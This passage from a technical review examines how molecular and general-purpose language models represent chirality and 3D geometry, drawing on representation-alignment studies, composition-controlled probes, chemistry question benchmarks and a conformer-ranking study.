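Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Molecular Chirality via Chiral Determinant Kernels*, use a close relative of the signed volume defined earlier, which changes sign under reflection. For a stereocentre at x₀ with neighbours x₁ to x₄ in a fixed order, it is

P = ((x₁ − x₀) × (x₂ − x₀)) · (x₄ − x₃).

This is the determinant of the 3 × 3 matrix whose rows are the three difference vectors. Moving or rotating the molecule leaves P unchanged. A reflection has determinant −1, so it reverses the sign of P.

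Suppose the stereocentre is at the origin and its neighbours, x₁ to x₄, are at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). The cross product of x₁ and x₂ is (0, 2, −2), and x₄ − x₃ is (0, −2, 2), so their dot product, P, is −8. Reflecting the molecule by changing the sign of every z-coordinate gives P = +8. In both versions, each neighbour is √3 from the centre and 2√2 from the other neighbours, so the distances are identical.

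If the neighbours are in Cahn-Ingold-Prelog order, a positive P means R and a negative P means S. Like the chiral tokens, the sign depends on the order of the neighbours, so assigning an R/S label still requires ranking them, even with coordinates.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues built this product into a network called ChiDeK, which works in four steps:

1. It takes the positions of each stereocentre and its four ordered neighbours. For a molecule whose handedness comes from blocked rotation about an axis, it uses one atom from each of the four groups around the axis.
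2. It forms the 3 × 3 matrix described above.
3. It multiplies the matrix by several sets of learned weights and computes a determinant from each result. These "chiral determinant kernels" turn one signed product into a longer list of numbers, and their design aims to preserve the sign.
4. It combines the list with information about the rest of the molecule through attention, and predicts the property.

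The table compares ChiDeK with other networks. In the ranking task, the networks predict which of two enantiomers has the better docking score. The last column is for predicting which way molecules with a chiral axis rotate polarised light.

| Model | Main input | R/S label | Ranking | Direction of rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DimeNet++ | Distances and angles | 65.7% | 58.4% | 50.0% |
| SphereNet | Distances, angles and torsions | 98.2% | 68.6% | 52.5% |
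| ChIRo | Coordinates, with features for handedness | 98.5% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Tetra-DMPNN | Bond graph with marked stereocentres | 99.7% | 70.1% | 50.0% |
| ChiDeK | Coordinates and signed products | 99.8% | 72.8% | 69.2% |

DimeNet++ does worst on R/S labels, as expected, but it should have scored 50% on a balanced set of exact mirror images. Its 65.7% accuracy suggests that the test set contains other clues, such as small differences between separately generated conformers.

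Tetra-DMPNN doesn't use coordinates, but it does nearly as well as ChiDeK on ordinary stereocentres. It tracks the order of a stereocentre's neighbours when it updates the atoms in a bond graph. As with EnzDecomp, a symbolic record of configuration can work about as well as coordinates.

Many molecules with a chiral axis are atropisomers, whose two forms share one SMILES string, so a model that reads only the string cannot distinguish them. Coordinates contain the missing information, but SphereNet and ChIRo, which are given coordinates, still score close to chance, so the network also needs features suited to the task.

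In an ablation of ChiDeK, most of the gain came from supplying the right vectors, and the determinant kernels added a little more. The model was tested on a related task, predicting the signs of peaks in a spectrum of circularly polarised light. Accuracy was 51.2% without the 3 × 3 matrix of vectors, 68.7% when an ordinary linear layer processed the matrix, and 71.2% with the kernels.

### Measuring agreement by nearest neighbours

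In December 2025, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues at MIT published the broadest comparison of string and coordinate models, *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, which covers the embeddings of 59 models. The string models included MoLFormer, ChemBERTa and ChemGPT, which reads SELFIES. The study also included three general-purpose language models: Qwen3 30B, GPT-OSS 20B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Most of the coordinate models were interatomic potentials, networks trained to predict the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them.

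Two models' embeddings may have different lengths and their individual numbers have no common meaning, so researchers can't compare them directly. The MIT team instead asked whether the models consider the same molecules similar. Their main measure, centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, works as follows:

1. Run the same 50,000 QM9 molecules through both models and record an embedding from the last hidden layer. If a model produces one list of numbers per atom, average the lists.
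2. Within each model, compute the inner product of every pair of embeddings and subtract the average. This gives a similarity Kᵢⱼ for molecules i and j in one model and Lᵢⱼ in the other.
3. Find each molecule's 25 nearest neighbours in each model. Keep the pair i, j only if j is among i's neighbours in both.
4. Add up Kᵢⱼ × Lᵢⱼ over the pairs that remain, and call the sum A(K, L).
5. Divide by what each model scores when compared with itself: A(K, L) / √(A(K, K) × A(L, L)).

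The result runs from 0 for noise to 1 for complete agreement. If all neighbours were equally similar, it would equal the fraction of neighbours the models share, so 5 shared neighbours out of 25 would give 0.2. Two unrelated models would share about 0.05% of their neighbours by chance. Any two models that encode a molecule's elements and rings will share many neighbours, so it is easy to score above chance.

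### String models and potentials on QM9

Edamadaka and colleagues describe the alignment between the groups of models in relative terms:

| Models compared | Alignment on QM9 |
|---|---|
| Coordinate models with each other | Strong |
| String models with each other | Strong |
| String models with interatomic potentials | Weaker, and highest between SMILES models and the Orb potentials |
| General-purpose models reading SMILES with chemical string models | Strong |
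| General-purpose models reading SMILES with interatomic potentials | Similar to that of chemical SMILES models |

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* also reports that the scores between string models and potentials exceed the highest ones reported between language and vision models. This comparison is loose because neighbour-based scores depend on the number of neighbours relative to the size of the dataset, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Studies of language and vision models have typically used 10 neighbours among 1,024 image-caption pairs, or about 1%, compared with 0.05% for the string models and potentials. A workshop abstract of the paper, based on 49 models, called the alignment between different input types "modest", while the full paper calls the representations "highly aligned".

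The paper gives a good reason not to interpret the alignment between string and coordinate models as shared geometry. QM9 lists one geometry for each of its small molecules, close to the lowest-energy shape. Edamadaka and colleagues therefore say that the bond graph captures most of the information relevant to the dataset, and that this explains the alignment. When each bond graph comes with only one shape, a potential that responds to shape will also appear to respond to the bond graph.

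This caution deserves more weight than the paper's title and abstract give it. Averaging a potential's output over all atoms gives roughly a count of the kinds of atomic surroundings in the molecule, such as carbons in rings or oxygens in hydroxyl groups. A string model can compute much the same count from the text. The study includes a random baseline but no comparison with a fingerprint that records only substructures. If such a fingerprint aligned with Orb as well as MoLFormer does, MoLFormer's alignment with Orb would not be evidence that it represents anything beyond the bond graph.

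Adding more conformers to the dataset would not solve the problem by itself, because a string model gives every conformer of a molecule the same embedding. That embedding cannot capture which conformers a potential represents similarly. Researchers could instead average the potential's embeddings over each molecule's conformers and test whether a string model matches these averages better than a fingerprint does.

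Agreement with these potentials also does not show whether a model represents handedness, because enantiomers have equal energies and a potential need not distinguish them. A string model that ignored the chiral tokens might agree with the potentials better than one that used them.

The alignment among string models may partly reflect spelling, because all the SMILES models read the same canonical strings and similar molecules often have similar strings. Ganeeva and colleagues' search test showed that even a language model without chemical training can match many molecules by their characters. Giving one model canonical strings and another randomly rewritten ones would show how much of the alignment remains when the spellings differ.

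### Raw coordinates in a language model

Edamadaka and colleagues also gave the general-purpose models atomic positions, as a text list of element numbers and x, y and z values. They describe the resulting representations as near-noise. When the same models read SMILES, their embeddings aligned well with those of chemical models, so the added spatial information did not help and the unfamiliar format made the representations worse.

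In one sample of its output, Qwen3 made errors before it reached any geometry. It misread the molecular formula at the start of the printout as a badly written SMILES string, then counted nine carbons and nine hydrogens in a list that contains seven carbons and ten hydrogens.

The result is specific to this way of presenting coordinates and extracting embeddings. The researchers took the embeddings before the models generated any text, so the models could not work out distances step by step. Most of the input consisted of digits, and the prompt didn't ask about the molecule's shape. A language model can learn to use such numbers, as Flam-Shepherd and Aspuru-Guzik's model did by training on coordinate files. Still, Qwen3, as used here, did not automatically turn a list of positions into an embedding like that of a potential or a SMILES model.

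### What shared neighbours can establish

Two models can give molecules the same neighbours even if only one of them represents geometry. Suppose one model records the number of carbons in a straight chain, and another records the distance between the ends of the fully stretched chain. With the bond lengths and angles used earlier for butane, the end-to-end distances are 2.54 Å for propane, 3.90 Å for butane, 5.07 Å for pentane and 6.40 Å for hexane. Both models would put the molecules in the same order and give them almost the same neighbours.

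Shi, Han and colleagues generalise this point by ranking tests of agreement by strength, so that passing a stronger test guarantees passing the weaker ones below it. Agreement on all distances between embeddings is near the top, and agreement on nearest neighbours is near the bottom. Stretching or compressing the distances in a model without changing their order leaves every neighbour the same. The MIT measure also accounts for how similar the neighbours are, but it uses only pairs that are neighbours in both models.

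Even if all the distances between embeddings matched in a language model and a model given coordinates, that would not establish that both encode three-dimensional structure in the same way. The distances are between whole molecules, not between atoms in a molecule, so they show which molecules a model represents as similar, but not whether the similarity comes from their shapes, substructures or names.

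High agreement between models can also come from shared gaps in what they represent. Edamadaka and colleagues took potentials trained on materials and tested them on larger molecules from the OMol25 dataset. The models predicted energies poorly, yet their embeddings contained very similar information, and the researchers concluded that the models were missing the same chemical features. MACE-OFF, a version of MACE trained on small organic molecules, predicted QM9 energies well, but its embeddings aligned weakly with those of the other accurate potentials, so a model can evidently be accurate without arranging molecules as the others do.

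Studies also disagree about which models are similar. Edamadaka and colleagues found that some versions of Orb V3 align strongly with MACE, although Orb's architecture does not enforce equivariance. They attribute this to a training penalty that pushes these versions towards the correct behaviour under rotation. Li and Walsh (2025) examined seven potentials in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*. According to Shi, Han and colleagues, Li and Walsh's results show almost no neighbour overlap between Orb V3 and MACE. Li and Walsh compared individual atoms in crystals, while Edamadaka and colleagues averaged over the atoms in each structure. If this difference explains the disagreement, a single alignment score is weak evidence of what two models have in common.

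The MIT results support the narrower conclusion that string models and potentials both capture information about which small molecules are similar and which are different, and that general-purpose language models capture much of it when they read SMILES. On QM9, the bond graph could supply nearly all of that information.

### Testing for geometry after removing composition

Probes can test for particular information more directly than similarity scores. In the March 2026 study described earlier, which covered ten coordinate models, Steier probed the residuals from a linear regression on composition. Six numbers described composition: the proportions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, and the number of atoms.

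This control matters because composition alone explains 39% of the variance in the HOMO-LUMO gap across QM9 molecules, 20% of that in the dipole moment and 70% of that in zero-point energy, the vibrational energy a molecule keeps even at absolute zero. The table shows how much of the variance in the gap a linear probe explained from the residuals.

| Architecture | Equivariant | Trained to predict the gap | Trained to predict energy |
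|---|---|---|---|
| PaiNN | Yes | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| ViSNet | Yes | 0.51 | – |
| MACE | Yes | 0.44 | 0.08–0.10 on QM9; 0.36 on a large materials dataset |
| ANI-2x | No | – | 0.33 |
| SchNet | No | – | 0.26 |
| DimeNet++ | No | – | 0.24 |

The training task affected the score more than the architecture did. Retraining PaiNN on energy lowered its score by 0.22, while the energy-trained PaiNN beat SchNet by only 0.05. Equivariance did not guarantee a high score either, since MACE did worse than SchNet when both learned energies from QM9. MACE may have learned poorly in that setting. Even before Steier removed composition, MACE's activations explained only 29% to 34% of the variance in the gap, less than composition alone explains.

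Training on the gap mainly improves scores for the gap itself. For the dipole moment, the three gap-trained models scored 0.14 to 0.17, while all the energy-trained models except the QM9 version of MACE scored 0.20 to 0.30. Steier interprets the scores as a measure of how accessible geometric information is, but training a network to predict a property makes that property easy to read from its activations without necessarily making geometry in general easier to read.

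A low linear score also doesn't mean the information is missing. ANI-2x scored 0.33 with a linear probe and 0.78 with a small neural network. But Steier showed that flexible probes can reconstruct composition from the residuals, and composition explains 0.39 of the variance. Reconstructed composition could account for most of the increase, so 0.78 isn't a reliable measure of geometry.

Removing composition would not be enough for a string model, because the residuals still reflect the bond graph, which a SMILES string encodes explicitly. A comparable test would also have to remove the graph's simpler features and the stereochemical marks.

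Removing a fingerprint by regression is harder than removing six numbers. A typical fingerprint has 2,048 entries and Steier's sample has only 2,000 molecules, so the regression could fit MoLFormer's activations almost perfectly and leave almost nothing to probe. Researchers would need fewer features or far more molecules, and would have to fit the regression and test the probe on different molecules. They should also run the procedure on a network that reads bond graphs, because a linear regression doesn't remove more complicated functions of the graph.

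The equivalent for string models of Steier's test on isomers would use diastereomers, which are stereoisomers that are not mirror images. They have the same atoms and bonds, so a predictor that ignores stereochemical marks cannot tell them apart, but the distances between their atoms can differ.

The test should include cases where the marks affect shape differently. In 1,2-dimethylcyclopropane, the two methyl groups are much closer together on the same side of the ring than on opposite sides. In 1,2-dimethylcyclohexane, the ring puckers, and the methyl groups are about equally far apart in the most stable shape of either form. A probe that had learned only that "same side" means "close together" would get the second ring wrong. Correct distance predictions from a probe on a string model's activations, for many such rings and including types absent from the probe's training data, would be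 much stronger evidence of geometry than a high alignment score.

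## Question benchmarks on SMILES and SELFIES

The simplest way to test a general-purpose language model is to give it a molecule as text and ask about it. This needs no access to the model's activations, so it also works on closed commercial models. But most benchmarks score only the final answer, and a model can correctly answer questions about handedness in several ways without representing the molecule in three dimensions.

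### One question about carvone

One string for the form of carvone that smells of spearmint is `CC1=CC[C@H](CC1=O)C(=C)C`. Suppose a model has to say whether its stereocentre is R or S. It can work out the label in writing:

1. List the neighbours in written order. They are a ring CH₂ group next to the ring's C=C bond, a hydrogen, a ring CH₂ group next to the C=O bond, and the side chain `C(=C)C`.
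2. Rank them. The side chain comes first because its first carbon attaches to three other carbons, counting the double-bonded one twice. The two CH₂ groups tie at this step, since each has one carbon and two hydrogens. One atom further out, the carbon of the C=O bond has oxygens, so the CH₂ next to it ranks higher. Hydrogen comes last.
3. Count the swaps. In written order, the neighbours' ranks are 3, 4, 2, 1. Sorting them takes three swaps, an odd number, so `@` becomes `@@`, which corresponds to R.

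A model may skip these steps and read `@` as S and `@@` as R, because `@` and S both mean anticlockwise. In this example, that shortcut gives S, which is wrong. Another string for the same molecule is `CC(=C)[C@@H]1CC=C(C)C(=O)C1`. Its ranks run 1, 4, 2, 3, and sorting them takes two swaps, so the token stays `@@`. For this string the shortcut gives R, which is correct only by coincidence.

The accuracy of reading `@` as S depends on the strings. In Orsi and Reymond's set of natural products, `@` made up 68% of the chiral tokens but S made up only 51% of the labels, so this shortcut must mislabel at least 17% of the stereocentres.

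The second string also shows how a model can rank the neighbours and work out the parity correctly but still give the wrong answer, only because it misread the string. The digit 1 after the bracket stands for the ring bond to the last carbon in the string, and that carbon takes the digit's place in the neighbour order. A model that overlooks this rule will list the two CH₂ groups in the wrong order, count one swap and answer S.

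A model may also recognise carvone and recall the label from a textbook.

### Counting and locating stereocentres

*MolecularIQ*, from January 2026, contains 5,111 questions about 849 molecules from PubChem. Models have to count a feature, list the atoms that have it, or write a molecule that meets given requirements. RDKit computes the correct answers, so no human or AI judge is involved. Five of the 30 features concern stereochemistry, including R or S stereocentres and double bonds with a marked or missing configuration.

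Listing atoms is a stricter test than counting them. One question requires a list of the R stereocentres in a molecule that has six stereocentres. If each were equally likely to be R or S, guessing "three" would give the correct count 31% of the time, but guessing each label would give the correct list only 1.6% of the time.

GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, got this question wrong. *MolecularIQ* prints the beginning of the model's reasoning among examples of common mistakes, which it says include using `@` and `@@` in place of the Cahn-Ingold-Prelog rules. In written order, the molecule's chiral tokens are `@@`, `@`, `@@`, `@`, `@@` and `@@`. Ranking the neighbours and counting swaps gives the correct labels, which are R, R, R, S, R and R. Reading `@@` as R and `@` as S would get five of the six right and still fail, because the benchmark gives no credit for a partly correct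 list. A model can therefore score low on such questions while getting many labels right. If it labelled each stereocentre correctly 89% of the time, it would get all six right only about half the time.

In a similar failure, GPT-OSS 120B had to count the aromatic rings in a molecule that has ten. The molecule's string used capital letters and alternating double bonds. The model looked for the lower-case letters that usually mark aromatic atoms, found none and answered zero.

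The benchmark covered 38 open-weight models, 27 of them general-purpose and 11 specialised in chemistry. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 47.5%, followed by Qwen-3 235B at 39.2%. The best chemistry model, ChemDFM-R, scored 8.7%. For 1,176 of the questions, no model ever gave a correct answer.

The paper plots accuracy for each feature in heatmaps, but its tables group the five stereochemical features with six others, such as aromatic rings and the longest carbon chain. The table below shows GPT-OSS 120B's results for this group of eleven on prompts with a single request, alongside its overall score, at three levels of reasoning effort.

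| Reasoning effort | Overall | Group: counting | Group: listing atoms | Group: writing a molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15.9% | 27.0% | 19.6% | 46.9% |
| Medium | 26.5% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 54.8% |
| High | 47.5% | 55.1% | 57.9% | 71.6% |

The three settings use the same trained network, but its accuracy at listing atoms nearly triples when it writes more before answering. This suggests that the model works out much of the answer in its written reasoning. It doesn't rule out a spatial representation that the model uses as it writes, but the gain can be explained without one, since RDKit computes every answer from the bond graph and its stereochemical marks.

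To find out where reasoning failed, the researchers had a language model grade the written reasoning on 300 questions that no model had answered correctly. The ten best models generally handled basic parsing and ring systems but did badly on functional groups, chemical properties and stereochemistry. However, the sample left out every question that any model had answered correctly, and only about half of the answers discussed stereochemistry.

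Spelling also affected the results. GPT-OSS 120B at high effort listed atoms correctly for 47.2% of questions with canonical strings and 43.6% with randomly ordered ones. The figure was 36.5% with alternating bonds in place of aromatic letters, and 28.9% with both changes. The comparison is approximate because the conditions used different molecules. The small effect of random order is encouraging, but it may not hold for questions about handedness, where reordering can flip the correct token. Checking this would require results for the stereochemistry questions broken down by spelling.

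### Harder problems and faulty descriptions

Most of MolecularIQ's questions have a single computable answer. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, instead wrote 203 difficult questions, mainly in organic chemistry, and arranged them in 50 bundles. They gave two scores to ten models. Scope is the share of all available points that a model earns. Depth rewards completing a linked series of questions: for each of 23 selected bundles, it equals

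2 × (scope points earned) × sin³(πω/2),

where ω is the fraction of the bundle completed. A model that earns half the points in a bundle gets only about 18% of the available depth score.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best among the models, with 27.8% on scope and 10.7% on depth. Human experts scored 36.3% on scope, so the questions are hard for people too.

One of the six ability categories is spatial imagination and three-dimensional thinking. GPT-5 scored highest in it, with 20.7%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 19.1%. Two models that answered without extended reasoning, Ling-1T and DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 15.5% and 16.0%, ahead of three of the eight reasoning models. The same two models scored at most 1.5% on recognising reaction types, below every reasoning model. Extended reasoning therefore seems to help less on the spatial questions than elsewhere. But the categories overlap (their points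 add up to 498.5 on a test worth 262), so the spatial score also depends on other skills.

Hu and colleagues consider SMILES the main bottleneck. They report that differences on questions with SMILES answers account for about 82% of the variance in overall scores, though part of that figure arises because those questions also count towards the overall score. A separate set of simpler questions gives clearer evidence. Models converted common names into systematic IUPAC names with 44.5% to 78.8% accuracy, but into SMILES strings with only 29.4% to 56.6%.

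Handedness may contribute to these errors. The systematic name of quinine specifies four stereocentres, and one extra `@` can make a SMILES string describe the wrong stereoisomer. The grading requires an exact match with the reference structure, and the paper doesn't separate stereochemical errors from wrong bonds. A model may also have memorised the names and strings of well-known compounds, so a correct answer doesn't necessarily show that it can derive one from the other.

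In *MOLERR2FIX*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can find mistakes in descriptions of molecules. They had models describe 525 molecules from their SMILES strings, and chemists then marked 1,193 errors in the descriptions. Of these, 111 (9.3%) were stereochemical, such as a wrong R/S or E/Z label. The paper doesn't give the number of correct stereochemical statements, so its figures don't show how often the models got stereochemistry wrong.

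The benchmark has four tasks: detect the types of error present, locate the faulty text, explain the mistake and correct it. xAI's Grok-3 was best at detection, with an F1 score of 66.6%. o4-mini was best at explaining errors, matching the chemists' explanations 43.1% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest rate of acceptable corrections, at only 12.5%. These scores combine all types of error, so they can't show whether stereochemistry is unusually hard.

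Even a separate score would need careful interpretation, because the correction task gives the model the faulty passage. If the only fault is a stereocentre wrongly labelled R, the model can correct it to S without reading the molecular string. Detection is a better test because the model has to compare the label with the string.

The models tested in all three benchmarks are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026, so their scores are more useful for studying how models fail than for judging what current systems can do.

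### Does the notation matter?

A model might encode the relevant chemistry and still answer poorly because of how the molecule is written. The June 2026 study *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* compared nine notations across 16 models and eight kinds of task. The notations included SMILES, SELFIES, IUPAC names, InChI, and two formats that list every atom and bond, CML and MolJSON. In this study, "canonical" SMILES omits stereochemical marks and "isomeric" SMILES includes them.

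The table covers seven of the notations. The second column shows how often each was best or statistically tied for best across all models and measures. The other columns give the accuracy of GPT-5.4-Mini, one of the two closed models tested.

| Notation | Times among the best | Counting atoms | Counting hydrogen-bond donors | Matching a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CML | 81 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 92.3% |
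| MolJSON | 75 | 100% | 79.5% | 96.2% |
| InChI | 72 | 100% | 68.2% | 94.9% |
| Canonical SMILES | 66 | 81.5% | 81.0% | 94.9% |
| IUPAC name | 64 | 91.0% | 73.0% | 96.2% |
| Isomeric SMILES | 63 | 80.5% | 81.5% | 100% |
| SELFIES | 13 | 40.5% | 19.5% | 71.8% |

Much of the pattern depends on what each notation states explicitly. InChI begins with the molecular formula, so a model can read atom counts directly. CML gives the number of hydrogens on each atom, which helps with identifying hydrogen-bond donors, such as OH and NH groups. For all 16 models, IUPAC names were among the best notations for matching a molecule to a description, probably because the descriptions contain fragments of the same names.

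Models may count badly from SELFIES because some of its symbols stand for numbers. The SELFIES string for L-alanine given earlier has five carbon symbols, but the decoder reads two of them as branch lengths, so the molecule has only three carbon atoms. Length alone is unlikely to explain the poor counting. SELFIES strings had a median of 101 tokens, compared with 28 for canonical SMILES, but CML and MolJSON were even longer.

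Familiarity from training doesn't explain the overall ranking either. MolJSON came second even though it appeared in April 2026, after every model in the study had been released. The models' training data certainly included JSON, the general data format MolJSON is based on, but not molecules written this way.

Familiarity with a notation matters more for models with specialised training. ChemDFM-R produced valid molecules 97.6% of the time when it wrote canonical SMILES, and never when it wrote CML or InChI. Its base model, Qwen2.5-14B, produced at least a few valid molecules in both of those notations. ChemDFM-R's specialised training, which probably consisted largely of SMILES, improved its use of SMILES at the expense of other notations.

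There is little evidence that any of these differences concern stereochemistry. The cleanest comparison is between the two kinds of SMILES, which differ mainly in whether they include stereochemical marks. When matching molecules to descriptions, the 16 models averaged 69% without the marks and 71% with them, a difference too small to interpret with only 78 questions. The wrong options also differed from the right one in other ways, so a model rarely needed the marks to choose correctly.

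The task most relevant to handedness, judging whether two strings describe the same molecule, has a more serious problem. With most notations, most models scored close to 25%, while random guessing would give 50%. The 500 pairs included stereoisomers, molecules that differed by one atom, and the same molecule written with its atoms in a different order. CML was among the best notations for 14 of the 16 models, and MolJSON for 13.

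A score so far below chance suggests a problem with the pairs or the grading. Canonical SMILES omits handedness, so two enantiomers have the same string, and a model that calls them the same molecule is marked wrong. The study's printed CML and InChI examples for L-alanine also omit handedness. Missing handedness can't explain the whole shortfall, but better models did worse, which also suggests a problem with the pairs or the grading. With CML, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 44.0%, while the much weaker Qwen3-4B scored 65.8%. The study doesn't report the stereoisomer pairs separately, so its results can't show that CML or MolJSON helps models with stereochemistry.

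Baker and colleagues presented an earlier comparison at the 2025 EMNLP conference, covering SMILES, SELFIES, InChI, IUPAC names and DeepSMILES, a simplified form of SMILES. According to *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, their comparison tested properties such as solubility and toxicity, using public datasets that models had probably seen in training. A notation could do well in such a test by helping a model recognise a familiar compound, so the comparison isn't suited to isolating stereochemistry.

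### Separating calculation from misreading

A better test of handedness would use each molecule four times: in two spellings that need opposite tokens, and then as the mirror image of each. For carvone, the set looks like this:

| String | Correct label | Label from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| `CC1=CC[C@H](CC1=O)C(=C)C` | R | S |
| `CC1=CC[C@@H](CC1=O)C(=C)C` | S | R |
| `CC(=C)[C@@H]1CC=C(C)C(=O)C1` | R | R |
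| `CC(=C)[C@H]1CC=C(C)C(=O)C1` | S | S |

A model that uses the shortcut answers exactly two of the four questions correctly. If a model earns credit only when all four answers are correct, guessing succeeds one time in 16 and the shortcut never does. Using unfamiliar molecules would make recall less likely.

Asking a model for its intermediate steps would help explain its wrong answers. It has misread the string if it lists the neighbours in the wrong order, and misapplied the ranking rules if it lists them correctly but ranks them wrongly. A benchmark could score the neighbour list, the ranking and the number of swaps separately, since software can compute all three. The written steps may not fully reflect how the model reached its answer, so researchers could also supply a correct neighbour list and see whether the error disappears.

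Even a perfect score on this test would show only that the model can determine configuration. A model that answers without written reasoning may still have calculated a parity in its activations. *MolecularIQ* describes a planned three-dimensional version with R/S labels, distance constraints and checks across several conformers. The R/S questions would have the same limitation as the current ones. Questions about distances could test more if a model can't answer them by counting bonds.

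## Ranking conformers from coordinates

A molecule's conformers all have the same bonds and differ in energy only because their shapes differ, so a model cannot rank them by counting bonds. To judge which conformer is more stable, it has to extract the relevant features of each shape from the coordinates and estimate how much they raise or lower the energy. Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 28 general-purpose language models in *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models Is Shaped by Human Language*. The best ones came close to a modern force field, but nearly all of them failed when judging by hydrogen bonds gave the wrong answer.

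### The ranking task

Each prompt contained 30 conformers of one molecule, written as lists of elements with x, y and z coordinates to eight decimal places. Prompts were typically about 29,000 characters long and included no name, SMILES string or list of bonds. The models had no tools and had to explain their reasoning before ranking all 30 conformers from most to least stable. The prompts listed effects to consider, such as ring strain, close contacts and hydrogen bonds, which are attractions between a hydrogen on an oxygen or nitrogen atom and another oxygen or nitrogen. Each model ranked each set three times, with the conformers shuffled differently each time.

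Of the 27 molecules, 25 came from GEOM, a public collection of computed conformers, and have at most nine heavy atoms. The other two, which have no conformers in public data, are a large ring compound that inhibits proteins called β-arrestins and a small hydroperoxide (a molecule with an O–O–H group).

The researchers calculated the correct order with r²SCAN-3c, a quantum-chemical method. They checked it on ten molecules against a more accurate method that takes more computation, and both gave the same order for all 1,213 pairs of conformers that differed in energy by at least 2 kcal/mol. The energies are for isolated molecules with their atoms in fixed positions, with no correction for solvent or temperature.

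### Scoring a ranking

The score is Kendall's tau, restricted to pairs of conformers at least 2 kcal/mol apart. If a model puts C of these pairs in the right order and D in the wrong order, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Suppose conformers P, Q, R and S have energies of 0, 1, 2.5 and 5 kcal/mol, and a model ranks them Q, P, S, R. Two of the six pairs, P–Q and Q–R, are less than 2 kcal/mol apart and don't count, so reversing P and Q doesn't lower the model's score. The model orders P–R, P–S and Q–S correctly and R–S incorrectly, which gives τ = (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

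The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, or 75% in this example. Random guessing scores 0 on average, and a fully reversed ranking scores −1. Semakin and colleagues averaged the score over the three runs and then over the molecules.

The threshold leaves 3,802 of the 11,745 pairs. It makes the reference order reliable but removes the pairs that are closest in energy. At room temperature, a gap of 2 kcal/mol means one conformer outnumbers the other by about 29 to 1. Butane's anti and gauche forms differ by only about 0.9 kcal/mol, so the threshold would exclude them.

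### Progress from 2024 to 2026

The table compares some of the models with three force fields and with the simple rule of choosing the conformer with more hydrogen bonds. The last column covers only pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds, so the rule cannot rank them.

| Model or method | Release | All reliable pairs | Equal hydrogen bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFF94 force field | 1996 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
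| GFN-FF force field | 2020 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | August 2026 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| UFF force field | 1992 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Hydrogen-bond rule | – | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | January 2025 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
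| Qwen 2.5 32B | September 2024 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Models from 2024 and early 2025 ranked conformers with close to chance accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ordered about five in six pairs correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about four in five.

The earlier and later models in this trend aren't directly comparable, because the three earliest each have only about 30 billion parameters and the study includes no leading commercial model from 2024. But size alone doesn't explain the improvement, since Qwen 3.8 27B scored 0.31 and the older, slightly larger Qwen 2.5 32B scored 0.00.

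UFF, the Universal Force Field, is a weak standard for this task. Fourteen language models had higher average accuracy, but UFF's accuracy varied so much between molecules that only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 beat it by a statistically significant margin. The researchers used RDKit's version of UFF, which has no electrostatic term. This probably explains its poor results where hydrogen bonds matter. On pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds, only those two models did better than UFF.

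MMFF94, a force field designed for organic molecules, remains far more accurate than any of the language models. However, MMFF94 and UFF received each molecule's bonds as input. GFN-FF had to infer them from the coordinates, as the language models did, so it is the fairest comparison.

### Which energy terms the rankings follow

An overall score doesn't reveal which features of the shapes a model used. Semakin and colleagues investigated this by splitting each energy difference into the seven terms that MMFF94 adds together. Three of them vary considerably between conformers:

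- **Electrostatics** covers attraction and repulsion between charged parts of the molecule, including most of the effect of a hydrogen bond.
- **Van der Waals** covers the weak attraction between nearby atoms and the strong repulsion when they get too close.
- **Torsion** covers the cost of twisting bonds to unfavourable angles.

The other four cover bond stretching, angle bending, the coupling between these two, and the bending of flat groups out of their plane. The researchers used only the eight molecules for which MMFF94 closely matched the reference energies, which provided 1,391 pairs. For each language model, they then fitted the formula

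P(correct) = σ(b + Σ cₜΔEₜ),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and b is a constant for each molecule. ΔEₜ is the contribution of term t to the energy difference, and is positive when that term favours the conformer that is really more stable. A large cₜ means that the model tends to be right when term t points to the right answer and wrong when it doesn't.

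A model that follows only electrostatics has c = 1 for that term and b = 0. If electrostatics favours the correct conformer by 3 kcal/mol, the model is right with probability σ(3), or 95%. If electrostatics favours the wrong conformer by 2 kcal/mol, the model's probability of being right is σ(−2), or 12%.

The 14 models that scored above UFF mostly fitted this description. Electrostatics made up a large share of the coefficients in most of them, although the van der Waals term varied more between conformers (by 3.74 kcal/mol on average, compared with 2.31 for electrostatics). The two best models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed from the rest. The van der Waals share was about 30% in Opus 5 and almost zero in Astra. Torsion's share in Astra was about 40%, roughly three times the next-highest figure.

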